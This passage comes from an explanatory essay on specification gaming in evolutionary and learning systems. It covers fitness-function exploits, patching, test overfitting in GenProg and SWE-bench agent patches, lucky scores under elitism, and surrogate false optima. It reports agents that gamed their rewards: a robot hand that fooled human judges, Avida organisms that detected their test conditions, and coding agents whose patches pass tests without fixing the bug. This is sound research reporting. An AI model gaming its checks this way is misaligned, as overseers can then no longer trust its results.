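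Local optima need a different fix from exploits. A candidate is at a local optimum if every small mutation makes it worse, although better candidates exist elsewhere. The fitness function may be correct, in which case the designer needs to improve the search. The designer can distinguish a local optimum from an exploit by checking whether the desired solution would outscore the current winner, as it would at a local optimum.

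Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled in a lagoon and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored more than any boat could by finishing the course normally, so a stronger search would only have found a more efficient way to circle. A Minecraft agent is a mixed case, because it exploited a loophole even though the total reward favoured honest play. It earned the reward for crafting an item by clicking on the recipe and closing the inventory too soon, which made the item appear without the agent having made it. Agents that started with better basic skills crafted real tools, which led to larger rewards later, while the first agent stayed stuck on the loophole.

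Sims's creatures may be a similar case to the Minecraft agent. A fast runner could cover more ground in ten seconds than a tower does by falling, and the fitness function would then rank the runner higher. But the search found towers much sooner, and once they filled the population, a creature that was only beginning to walk had little chance of being selected as a parent.

Welcome inventions can look like exploits at first. Babak Hodjat tested a distributed evolution system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program has to learn which of several input signals to forward. The system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters assumed that the fitness calculation had a bug, but when they checked the solution on every possible case, it was always correct. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated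 them. A solution that uses an undocumented feature of the machinery is therefore not necessarily an exploit, though this one might still fail on an engine that evaluated rules in a different order.

Another invention on Lehman and colleagues' list is harder to judge. Digital organisms earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it, but they could not sense where the trail ended. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the right number. This solution is elegant if the designer only wanted that trail followed, but it is a failure that the test did not reveal if the designer wanted organisms that could follow trails of any length.

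### The robot that walked on its elbows

The hardest case to classify is a six-legged robot from a 2015 experiment by Antoine Cully and colleagues. They wanted the robot to adapt to damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. Before any damage occurred, they used MAP-Elites to build a library of gaits in simulation. The library was a grid with six dimensions, one for the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Each cell kept the fastest gait found for its combination of six fractions. A damaged robot could then try gaits from the library until one worked.

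The team thought that no gait could fill the cell in which each of the six feet touched the ground 0% of the time. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The flip did not affect the measurement because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to record the settled gait rather than the starting position.

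Lehman and colleagues list this walk among legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit, although Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections. The later collection compares the walk with the movement of a simulated humanoid. Researchers looking for varied gaits removed the rule that ended a trial when the humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands up and hardly touching the ground with its feet.

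Whether a result is an exploit does not depend on whether it surprised the designers. Feldt was surprised by worthless programs, while Hodjat's team was surprised by a program that was correct in every case. Exploits can also become familiar. An engineer who has read about Sims expects to see towers, but they are still exploits because they cannot walk. Surprise is a good reason to investigate a result, and in Feldt's and Hodjat's cases the investigation showed whether it was an exploit.

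The designer's intention is a better guide to whether a result is an exploit when that intention is definite. Sims wanted creatures that moved by their own effort, so a falling tower fails even if it has high fitness. Cully's team had no such definite intention for the empty cell. They asked for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, and a robot that moves without its feet touching the ground has to push with something else. One could argue that they intended the robot to stay upright, but they seem not to have considered the alternative. An intention worked out only after seeing the result can support calling it an exploit or accepting it as a valid solution.

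Whether a result counts as an exploit depends largely on what it is for. The library exists to give a damaged robot gaits to try, so for a robot with six ruined feet, an elbow walk is better than an empty cell. The same gait would fail if the robot had to carry a load on its back. Similarly, the humanoid's hip movement succeeds in a search for varied gaits but fails in a benchmark for upright walking.

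Whether a candidate is an exploit depends on whether it serves the purpose for which the designer ran the search. If any later benefit counted, no result could be called an exploit, because someone might still find a use for it. Feldt's overflowing braking programs helped inspire work on using evolution to test software, but they are still exploits because that was not the purpose of the search. The elbow walk is a useful invention, as long as it also works on the physical robot.

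The same standard applies to a robot arm that Lehman and colleagues list among results that exposed bugs. The experimenters had disabled the arm's gripper and expected it only to push a small box around clumsily. The search found ways to hit the box so that it forced the gripper open and became wedged inside, and the arm could then carry it to many positions. The search was collecting ways to move the box to as many places as possible, and this one worked, although Lehman and colleagues say it undermined the experimenters' intent. The arm is the same kind of case as the elbow-walking robot, though the collection classifies them differently.

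### What the two collections can show

The two collections are the broadest evidence available on exploits in evolutionary search, and much of their material is first-hand. Lehman and colleagues included as co-authors the researchers whose stories they selected, and they describe their collection as fact-checked. Of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public descriptions. Together, the collections show that exploits have occurred in robotics, program repair, optics, geophysics and games, over about three decades, and in the work of experienced researchers.

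The totals, however, include cases that are not exploits. Two of the four categories in the 2018 collection cover unexpectedly good solutions and resemblances to biology, so nothing went wrong in many of its 32 anecdotes. The later collection opens with four accounts of superhuman or otherwise impressive play. Most of its other cases come from reinforcement learning or language models, and only a few involve evolutionary search.

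Both collections are also biased towards exploits that make good stories. Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions. A program that deletes its own answer key makes a better story than a controller whose score is 5% too high because of a badly placed sensor, though the second kind of failure could be far more common. The collections can show how people discovered exploits, but they can't show how many were missed, because nobody could submit an exploit that had gone unnoticed.

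Lehman and colleagues say that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This ranking is the impression of people with long experience, and it doesn't include how often each kind of surprise occurs. They suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, but this would miss unnoticed exploits and include welcome surprises. To estimate how often exploits occur, researchers would have to record every fitness function they tried, including the ones they abandoned, and check the winners from each by an independent method.

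### Patching the fitness function

The usual remedy is to patch each exploit and run the search again. This depends on someone noticing each exploit, on the search being able to reach few enough exploits that they run out, and on patches not creating new ones. If all three conditions hold, repeated patching leads to a fitness function whose winners do what the designer wanted.

The case for patching is strong in simulation. In the office example, a simulated search took under six days, so a designer could go through ten bad fitness functions in about two months, and Lehman points out that the failures would use up little besides time and computation. Experience also supports patching. Sims's later creatures became famous for how they walked, swam and jumped. Lehman and colleagues report that in every program-repair case they describe, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours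 eventually produced properly repaired programs. Repairing a simulator can also benefit later projects that use it.

People are most likely to notice an exploit when the result is absurd. One search for a system of lenses met the formal specification with a lens more than 20 metres thick. Other exploits look like success until a specialist examines them. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary computation to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The layouts scored very well on a standard criterion, and the experimenters were delighted, but a specialist said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them.

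Candidates can also exploit human evaluators. In a reinforcement-learning experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, human judges watched video clips and chose the one in which a robot hand seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers noticed and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

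A designer who patches every exploit they recognise is left with good candidates and the exploits they do not recognise. After many rounds of patching, winners that look right are some evidence that the fitness function has improved, but they may still be exploits that the designer cannot detect.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, this condition holds only in trivial cases, such as when the proxy or the true reward is constant. For finite sets of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist.

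An evolutionary search evaluates a finite number of candidates, so the negative result does not rule out successful patching. But the positive result establishes only that suitable pairs of functions exist, and a designer's patches may not produce one. The finite set must also include every candidate the search might produce, not just those it has produced so far.

In practice, a designer needs to remove only the exploits that the search is likely to find. Because larger searches find rarer exploits, a patched fitness function is reliable only for searches about as powerful as the ones used to test it.

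A better search method, like a larger search, can expose flaws in a reward function. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack reached a 40% success rate on the task of finding a character called the Oracle, which earlier methods had often failed to do. The agent never left the first level. It ate a yellow mold that caused hallucinations, which made monsters appear as other creatures at random, and the reward function registered success when one of them looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had used the same reward function without exposing this flaw. The researchers suspected that their agent explored more deeply because it used a language model to judge what counts as progress.

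The weakest premise is that patches open no new exploits. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. The next winners had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as good, and Krcah could see that they were not jumping only by watching them. The new rule created this exploit, because a high foot earned nothing under the old one.

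Other patches only reveal exploits that were already there. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, and the next search broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. The second fault had probably been in the model from the start but went unnoticed because exploiting the first gave higher fitness. Each repair leaves fewer exploits of this sort, while a patch like Krcah's can replace one exploit with another indefinitely.

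It is not always clear which of these has happened. Dharna and colleagues say that the StarCraft agents ran out of bounds after researchers had patched an earlier exploit, in which the agents let enemy shields regenerate and then damaged them again for more reward. But one of the researchers says the agents ran away in the first experiments without such added rewards, so the behavior may not have followed the patch.

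Ofria needed two patches to stop the exploit. He first gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one, so that organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the profitable tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and survivors went on to replicate faster. Ofria finally stopped the increase by measuring replication rate, the quantity he wanted to hold constant, in the normal environment. He tracked it along each line of descent and removed any running organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

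Dharna and colleagues argue that retraining a system after each exploit cannot reliably prevent it from exploiting unforeseen weaknesses later, and they cite the Avida experiment among others. In that experiment a sensible patch failed, which supports their claim, but Ofria's last patch succeeded, so patching can sometimes work.

Patching works much less well when trials are costly or dangerous. A designer limited to two physical runs cannot try ten fitness functions. Lehman notes that if the evolving robots share an office with people, even the first version of the fitness function must not lead to harm. The tokamak team found a good patch, but they learned that they needed it from the strain on the coils. If the coils had broken, the team would have learned the same thing but had no machine on which to use the patch.

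## Overfitting to test cases and to lucky scores

An evolutionary search can select a bad solution even when the fitness function measures what the designer wants, if it tests candidates on too few cases. For example, someone who wants a program that sorts any list of numbers might score candidates by how many of ten test lists they sort correctly. A search that tries thousands of programs can find one that overfits, sorting those ten lists but failing on most others.

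Noise causes a similar error. For example, a mediocre controller can score well because its trial started near a pile of dust. When tests are few or noisy, the score estimates the right quantity, but from too little evidence.

### Where overfitting ends and misspecification begins

Suppose a faulty program gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs. It passes n randomly chosen tests with probability 0.9^n, which is 12% for 20 tests and 0.003% for 100. If a search tries 1,000 such programs, about 122 of them will pass 20 tests, but there is only a 3% chance that any will pass 100. Keeping that chance below 1% takes 110 tests for 1,000 programs and 175 for a million, so the number of tests required grows much more slowly than the number of programs tried. Rarer faults require more tests. If the programs fail on only 0.1% of inputs, keeping the chance below 1% takes about 11,500 tests for 1,000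 programs.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the programs were chosen independently of the tests. An evolutionary search breeds from the programs that passed the most tests, so it favours programs that fit those particular cases.

One can tell overfitting from misspecification by asking whether unlimited testing would fix the fault. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to repair a faulty sorting program with GenProg. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. This fitness function is misspecified, since an empty list would pass any number of such tests. Also checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input would fix the problem.

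Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters randomly changed which objects were edible in each generation, but they always alternated food and poison. According to Lehman and colleagues, high-scoring networks ignored the objects and simply ate after poison and refused after food. More trials in the same order would not have helped, because these networks would still have scored highest. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

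The rule in that experiment was sound: it rewarded eating food and punished eating poison. The networks overfitted because the trials covered too narrow a part of the task, and repeating those trials would not have shown it. "Unlimited testing" therefore has to mean testing on all the cases the designer cares about, not just running more tests from the same source.

The expected results in the tests also have to be right. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and pointed out that running more tests covers more behaviour but does not verify the expected results. If an expected result is wrong, a correct program scores lower than one that reproduces the mistake, however many tests the designer adds.

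### How GenProg evolves patches

Program repair provides unusually good evidence on overfitting, because researchers can write new tests for a finished patch and see whether it still works. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, describe how GenProg produces a patch. The user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg concentrates its changes on the statements that run during the failing tests. It can delete code or copy code from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who got something wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

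A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes. The search ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

Earlier work had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 defects in programs such as PHP, Python and Wireshark. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked the 414 patches behind that figure in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They applied each patch, recompiled the program and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches passed the tests that all 414 had supposedly passed, and only five, covering two defects, were correct.

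A faulty evaluator had accepted the 304 patches that failed their own tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not whether the image it produced was correct. For PHP, the test script was written in PHP and the patched version of PHP ran it, so a patch could crash the script and the evaluator would record a pass. More scripts of the same kind would not have helped, so about three-quarters of the 409 wrong patches were due to a faulty evaluator rather than too few tests.

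The other 105 wrong patches produced the right output on every test and were overfitted. Of the 110 patches that really passed, 104 were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or inserting a single early return or exit. Typically, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature removed the fault without lowering fitness. A libtiff patch deleted a badly written overflow check and reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary tasks such as decompressing files.

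Qi and colleagues then built a system, Kali, that can do little except remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3. GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2, so its more elaborate search did no better than simple deletion on these defects.

Better tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again from the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. GenProg may have been unable to write the right patches. Another repair system could in principle write correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could do so for only 3 of those. The fitness function also offered little guidance.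 Most of the defects had a single failing test, so the unpatched program scored one test short of perfect, and a partial repair scored no higher.

### How well passing programs generalise

To measure overfitting under controlled conditions, Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had written as homework, such as one that finds the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution, aiming to exercise every branch of the code. One set could guide the repair while the other stayed hidden.

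GenProg made 62,240 attempts to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. It found a patch that passed all the tests it was given in 26% of attempts, and it found at least one such patch for 60% of the versions. The median patch passed 75% of the hidden tests. If a program had passed most of the instructor's tests before the repair, GenProg was about as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them. Patches overfitted more when GenProg was given only a quarter or half of the instructor's tests.

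One of the median-finding programs, for example, failed on the numbers 2, 0, 1, whose median is 1. GenProg, working from the six generated tests, added a rule to return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. The patched program passed all six tests, but for 6, 2, 8 it returned 8, whereas the student's original had correctly returned 6.

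GenProg trims unnecessary edits from its patches, but this did not reduce overfitting, even though a shorter patch seems less likely to treat the test cases specially. Taking a majority vote among several GenProg patches for the same fault did not help significantly either. The students' own repairs also overfitted, and neither GenProg nor a second tool based on random search differed significantly from them. The programs were tiny and each test set had at most ten tests, so the 75% figure may not apply to larger software.

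Much genetic programming builds programs from scratch instead of repairing one that nearly works, as GenProg does. Benchmarks for building programs from scratch also divide test cases into visible and hidden sets. The search uses the visible inputs and their correct outputs, and a program counts as a solution only if it also handles a larger set of hidden cases. The share of runs that reach a perfect score on the visible cases and then fail on the hidden ones directly measures overfitting. As in the calculation above, a perfect visible score is weaker evidence that a program is correct when there are few cases or the search is long.

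### Patches from coding agents

Researchers now judge software agents built on language models in much the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. An agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and its patch counts as a solution if it passes the test files that the project's developers changed for their own fix. Most of these agents do not evolve populations of patches, and they do not see the tests, so the results show how much such tests miss even when no search is using them to select patches.

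Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the projects' complete test suites on patches that the benchmark had accepted from three agents, and 7.8% failed. They also used a language model to search for tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently, and found one for 29.6% of the patches. Not every difference is a mistake, and when they inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

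One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. A mathematics library sometimes rejected points for having imaginary coordinates when their coordinates were real. The agent's patch turned off the check in the setting where this happened, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used adversarial tests to find more wrong patches. A language model wrote patches that were subtly wrong but passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The benchmark had accepted 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logical errors and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

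Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues first had to correct their tests for 53 of the 500 problems, because those tests required details of the developers' own solution. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict in the same way, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. Wu and colleagues describe another risk in a repair system that generated extra tests by recording what the faulty program did. These tests usually helped protect working features, but they could also require the faulty behavior that needed repair.

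More tests of behaviour would not catch some failures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. This figure is adjusted for their own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. They rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, which more tests could have caught. They rejected others for being verbose or not following the project's standards. If the true objective is a patch that the project would accept, the tests are misspecified because they do not measure verbosity or adherence to those standards.

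One experiment that Wu and colleagues discuss suggests that selecting on tests makes overfitting worse. Language models wrote patches for 449 problems, and a separate tool generated tests for them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its patches using the results of the generated tests, 251 passed, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. So 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but only 8 more passed the hidden tests as well. With GPT-4o, the corresponding increases were 22 and 9.

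Evolutionary coding agents select candidates by their test results throughout the search. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied three such systems to ten problems in computer systems, including scheduling jobs in the cloud. They conclude that the solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators" and recommend a diverse set of tests. But running more tests on each candidate means evaluating fewer candidates on the same budget. Wu and colleagues cite a study of small programs in which larger test suites reduced overfitting but could reduce the number of correct repairs found within a fixed budget.

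### How elitism preserves a lucky score

Suppose each of 200 controllers collects 40 grams of dirt on average, and luck makes single-trial scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 5 grams. The highest of the 200 scores will be about 54 grams. Elitism copies that controller into the next generation, and many programs copy its score too, to avoid running another trial.

The next generation contains 199 new controllers whose true score is also 40 grams. There is about a 50% chance that at least one of them beats the record by luck. If none does, the record is kept, so the best score never falls. After 100 generations it is the highest of about 20,000 trials, or roughly 60 grams. A graph of the best score appears to show steady progress, although no controller has improved.

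If a better controller then appears, averaging 45 grams, it must score three standard deviations above its average to match the record, which happens about once in 740 trials. It can still breed, because the record holder occupies only one of the 200 places in the population. But the record holder wins every tournament it enters, and the designer is likely to choose it at the end. With elitism, the error from the winner's curse therefore grows throughout the search. Algorithms that keep the best half of the population with their old scores are more vulnerable, because controllers with lucky scores can fill half the places.

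### Re-evaluation, averaging and age limits

The simplest remedy is to test the elite again in every generation. With one elite controller, this adds one trial per generation, or about 0.5%. If the algorithm keeps 100 parents and adds 100 offspring, re-testing all the parents doubles the number of trials.

The lucky controller will score about 40 grams on its second trial, so it keeps its advantage for only one generation. But if the new score replaces the old one, a controller that really is better can lose its place after one bad trial. Averaging all of a controller's scores is safer. After nine ordinary trials, the average of the controller that first scored 54 grams falls to about 41. Newcomers still have an unfair advantage, because each has had only one trial and the luckiest of 199 will again score about 54. The most promising newcomers therefore need extra trials before one of them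 replaces the elite.

A designer can also give every candidate several trials from the start and average the results. Four trials per candidate halve the standard deviation of the error, but a fixed number of trials then covers only a quarter as many candidates. The table compares four ways to spend 1,000 trials when true values and single-trial errors are independent and both standard normal. For each, it gives the average true value of the candidate with the best result. When candidates are re-tested, the choice among them uses only the later trials.

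| Use of 1,000 trials | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, 1 trial each | 2.29 |
| 250 candidates, 4 trials each | 2.52 |
| 100 candidates, 10 trials each | 2.39 |
| 800 candidates, 1 trial each, then 10 more for each of the top 20 | about 2.9 |

Some averaging helps, but running the extra trials on the most promising candidates works much better. GEPA, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues used, also tests in stages, running a new program on the full set of cases only after it shows an improvement on a small batch.

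Regularized evolution, a method introduced in 2019 for designing neural networks, limits the age of candidates instead. At each step it draws a random sample from the population, mutates the best candidate in the sample, adds the child, and discards the oldest candidate in the population, whatever its score. In a population of 200 with samples of ten, a candidate enters about ten samples before it is discarded. Even if a lucky score makes it the best in every one, it produces only about ten children, and each child is evaluated separately. If the algorithm discarded the worst candidate rather than the oldest, the lucky one could survive an entire run of 20,000 steps and produce about 1,000 children.

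Age limits need no extra trials, but they discard good candidates along with lucky ones. A good controller survives only through its offspring, which mutation has changed and usually made worse. A designer can keep a list of the best candidates outside the population, but their scores may be inflated by luck, as an elite's may be, so they need re-testing before use. Age limits also don't remove exploits that offspring inherit.

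Designers sometimes remove the noise by giving every candidate the same starting conditions. This makes comparisons fair, but it can replace lucky scores with overfitting. A controller can evolve to suit one scattering of dust, its offspring inherit the advantage, and repeating the trial gives the same high score. It is better to change the dust in each generation and use the same dust for all the candidates in that generation. The only extra work is testing the elite again.

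### Lucky scores in quality-diversity archives

MAP-Elites, the grid-based form of quality-diversity search, applies elitism in every cell. A new solution replaces the one in a cell only if it scores higher, and the stored solution normally keeps its original score. Suppose a grid has 1,000 cells, each cell has received 20 controllers whose true score is 40 grams, and the noise is the same as before. The average score in the archive will be about 49 grams. After 200 such controllers per cell, it will be about 54 grams, again with no improvement in the controllers' true performance.

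Re-testing takes more trials here because there are so many elites. Testing each of the 1,000 occupants once more takes as many trials as five generations of 200 controllers, and testing each ten more times takes as many as 50 generations. If an occupant turns out to have been merely lucky, the search may already have discarded a better controller that once competed for the cell. Keeping a few runners-up in each cell avoids this loss, but they need re-testing too.

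Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. A walking robot whose foot slips during its trial may enter the archive under a gait it does not normally use. If other candidates compete for that cell, a poor walker will probably be replaced, but in an otherwise empty cell it can stay indefinitely. Mistakes therefore tend to collect among the rarest behaviours. Running several trials before a candidate enters the archive reduces both this error and the error in its score. A designer can save trials by repeating them only for candidates that would fill an empty cell or replace an occupant.

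## Learned models in place of expensive evaluations

A designer can correct for luck by repeating a trial that takes seconds, but if a trial takes hours, there may not be time to run it even once for every candidate. Jin reports in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that a detailed simulation of airflow can take over ten hours on a high-performance computer. The usual solution is to train a surrogate model on the results of a few slow trials.

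Repeating a prediction does not remove a surrogate's errors, and offspring tend to inherit them, as with a misspecified fitness function.

### How surrogate-assisted evolution works

Suppose the office robot's controller has 20 adjustable settings, and the only trustworthy score comes from the half-hour inspection. The search then runs as a loop:

1. Inspect a small initial sample. *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy* (2025) starts with five true evaluations per variable, which here means 100 inspections, or 50 hours.
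2. Fit a model that predicts the inspection result from the 20 settings.
3. Run the evolutionary search on the model's predictions. This is fast because no robot has to move.
4. Choose a few of the resulting candidates and inspect them.
5. Add the new results to the data, refit the model and return to step 3.

Ten rounds of ten inspections would add 50 hours, bringing the total for the whole search to 100 hours. Inspecting every candidate would take 50,000 hours.

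The model in step 2 can take several forms. A second-order polynomial has a constant and a term for each setting, each square and each pair of settings. With 20 settings, that makes 231 coefficients, so it needs at least 231 inspections, more than the whole budget above. A neural network can be trained on fewer, but many different networks will then fit the data equally well and give different predictions elsewhere. Kriging, or Gaussian process regression, bases its predictions on measured candidates nearby and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

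Surrogates can also stand in for people. In interactive evolution, a person picks the parents by eye and soon gets tired. Lehman notes that such searches are hard to scale up without either a learned model of the person's choices or many people.

### False optima

A false optimum is a best point of the model that is not a best point of the true function. For a simple example, let a candidate be a single number x between 0 and 6, with a true value of 4x − x². The best candidate is x = 2, worth 4. The designer has measured only x = 0, 0.5 and 1, which gave 0, 1.75 and 3. The straight line that fits these results best is

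y = 0.08 + 3x.

The line passes within 0.17 of every measurement and accounts for 99% of the variation between them. A search on the line selects x = 6, where the line predicts about 18. The true value there is 24 − 36 = −12, the worst in the range.

Jin warns that a model can fit its training data very well and still have false optima, and considers false optima more harmful in evolutionary search than a less accurate fit. Checking the line against its own data would not have revealed its large errors, which all lie beyond x = 1, where there were no data.

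Measuring x = 6 and refitting removes this false optimum but creates another. The new line slopes downwards, so it is highest at x = 0, where it predicts 2.6 but the true value is 0. A straight line cannot peak in the middle of the range, however many measurements the designer adds.

A quadratic curve fitted to the first three measurements would have matched the true function exactly. But if the measurement at x = 0.5 had been 1.5 instead of 1.75, the three points would have lain on the line y = 3x, and the quadratic would also have sent the search to x = 6. Measuring x = 6 would then have corrected the model, because the refitted quadratic peaks at almost exactly x = 2. Evaluating a false optimum with the true function therefore helps most when the model is flexible enough to fit the new measurement.

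Honda Research Institute Europe's *Approximate fitness functions*, a patent on managing surrogates, describes the same failure in neural networks. One network learned a standard test function of two variables from 600 points left over from an earlier search. The function's minimum is at (0, 0), but the network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the search converged there. Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minimum. With twelve variables, adding 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones did not stop the search from converging in the wrong place, even though the network fitted its training data well. Random points cover large spaces poorly. With twelve variables, testing every combination of just three values per variable would take 531,441 evaluations.

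### True evaluations during the search

In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that evolution converges to the wrong solution when the model has false optima. They proposed two ways to use the true function alongside the model. Individual-based control evaluates some candidates in each generation with the true function and the rest with the model. Generation-based control evaluates every candidate with the true function in some generations and uses only the model in the others, which suits computers that can run many evaluations in parallel.

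The Honda patent tested individual-based control on a function of twelve variables, with 12 offspring per generation and results averaged over ten runs. When the algorithm picked candidates for true evaluation at random, the search did not converge properly unless it evaluated at least 9 of the 12. Picking the candidates with the best predicted fitness worked much better, but the search still needed more than 7 evaluations per generation to get close to the optimum. When the network also learned from each new result, evaluating about half the offspring was enough. A second test function gave similar figures, 6 without refitting the network and 5 with it.

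Refitting matters because the search ranks true scores and predictions together. In the example above, measuring x = 6 lowers its score to −12, but x = 5.9 keeps its prediction of about 17.8 until the line is refitted. Without refitting, a search can move from one unmeasured candidate to the next, following the same incorrect line.

Evaluating the candidates with the best predictions corrects the model where it is too optimistic. It seldom corrects pessimistic errors, because a good candidate with a poor prediction neither becomes a parent nor receives a true evaluation. Choosing candidates at random would find some of these, but it would use most of the true evaluations on candidates that were unlikely to become parents.

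In these tests, the surrogate saved only about half of the true evaluations in each generation. For generation-based control, the patent likewise recommends true evaluation in more than half of the generations if the model has false optima. It also proposes an adaptive version, which compares recent predictions with true results and uses true evaluation in more generations when the error is large. This assumes that the model's error in the region the population has just searched is a good guide to its error in the region it searches next. That is usually reasonable, since most mutations are small, but it fails for a rare mutant that behaves in a completely new way.

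Newer methods use true evaluations more sparingly. In the generation-based method of the 2025 study, the population evolves on the surrogate alone for a set number of generations, then only the candidate with the best predicted score gets a true evaluation. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) keeps the full simulator as a "corrective oracle". In the strategy it describes as best, the surrogate ranks all offspring, the simulator re-evaluates the top group, and the rest keep their predicted scores. It also describes earlier work in which a surrogate inside the search loop gave solutions about as good as those from full simulation, with much less computation.

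### Uncertainty estimates and penalties for leaving the data

Some models can estimate how uncertain their predictions are. *Evolution Strategies assisted by Gaussian Processes* uses such a model to pick the most promising offspring for true evaluation. Subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted score keeps the search near well-measured candidates, while adding it moves the search towards unexplored ones. Jin reports that encouraging exploration improved results, especially on functions with many local optima. But adding uncertainty makes sense only if the chosen candidates are then truly evaluated, since otherwise the search favours candidates just because they are hard to predict.

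Both uses depend on an accurate uncertainty estimate. For the straight line above, the standard formula gives the prediction at x = 6 a standard error of about 1.6, but the prediction is wrong by 30. The formula accounts for measurement noise and distance from the measured points, but it assumes that the true function is a straight line.

A cruder method subtracts a penalty that grows with a candidate's distance from the data. The line rises by 3 for each unit of x, so x = 6 still scores highest under a penalty of 2 per unit beyond x = 1. A penalty of 4 per unit moves the choice back to x = 1, which has a true value of 3, but the search can no longer reach x = 2, which has a true value of 4. The method assumes that candidates close to the data behave like the data and that the designer knows how steep to make the penalty. Someone who could measure a few candidates beyond x = 1 would soon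 find a good penalty.

Sometimes no new ground-truth evaluation is possible, for instance when the only data come from a laboratory that has closed. The designer can still use penalties and uncertainty estimates, but has no way to tune them. Another option is to train a second model on data held back from the first and look for candidates on which the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both models can make the same mistake where neither has data. The designer therefore cannot find out whether a predicted improvement far from the data is real or a false optimum. The safest results from such a search are small improvements on known candidates.

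### Evolved images that fool a classifier

The best-known experiments on exploiting learned models date from the 2010s, and their results apply to the models of that time. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures using a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, such as starfish and baseball. A picture's fitness was the network's confidence that it belonged to a class, and MAP-Elites kept the highest-scoring picture for each class. The network took the place of a person judging the pictures, which the researchers had hoped would be recognisable.

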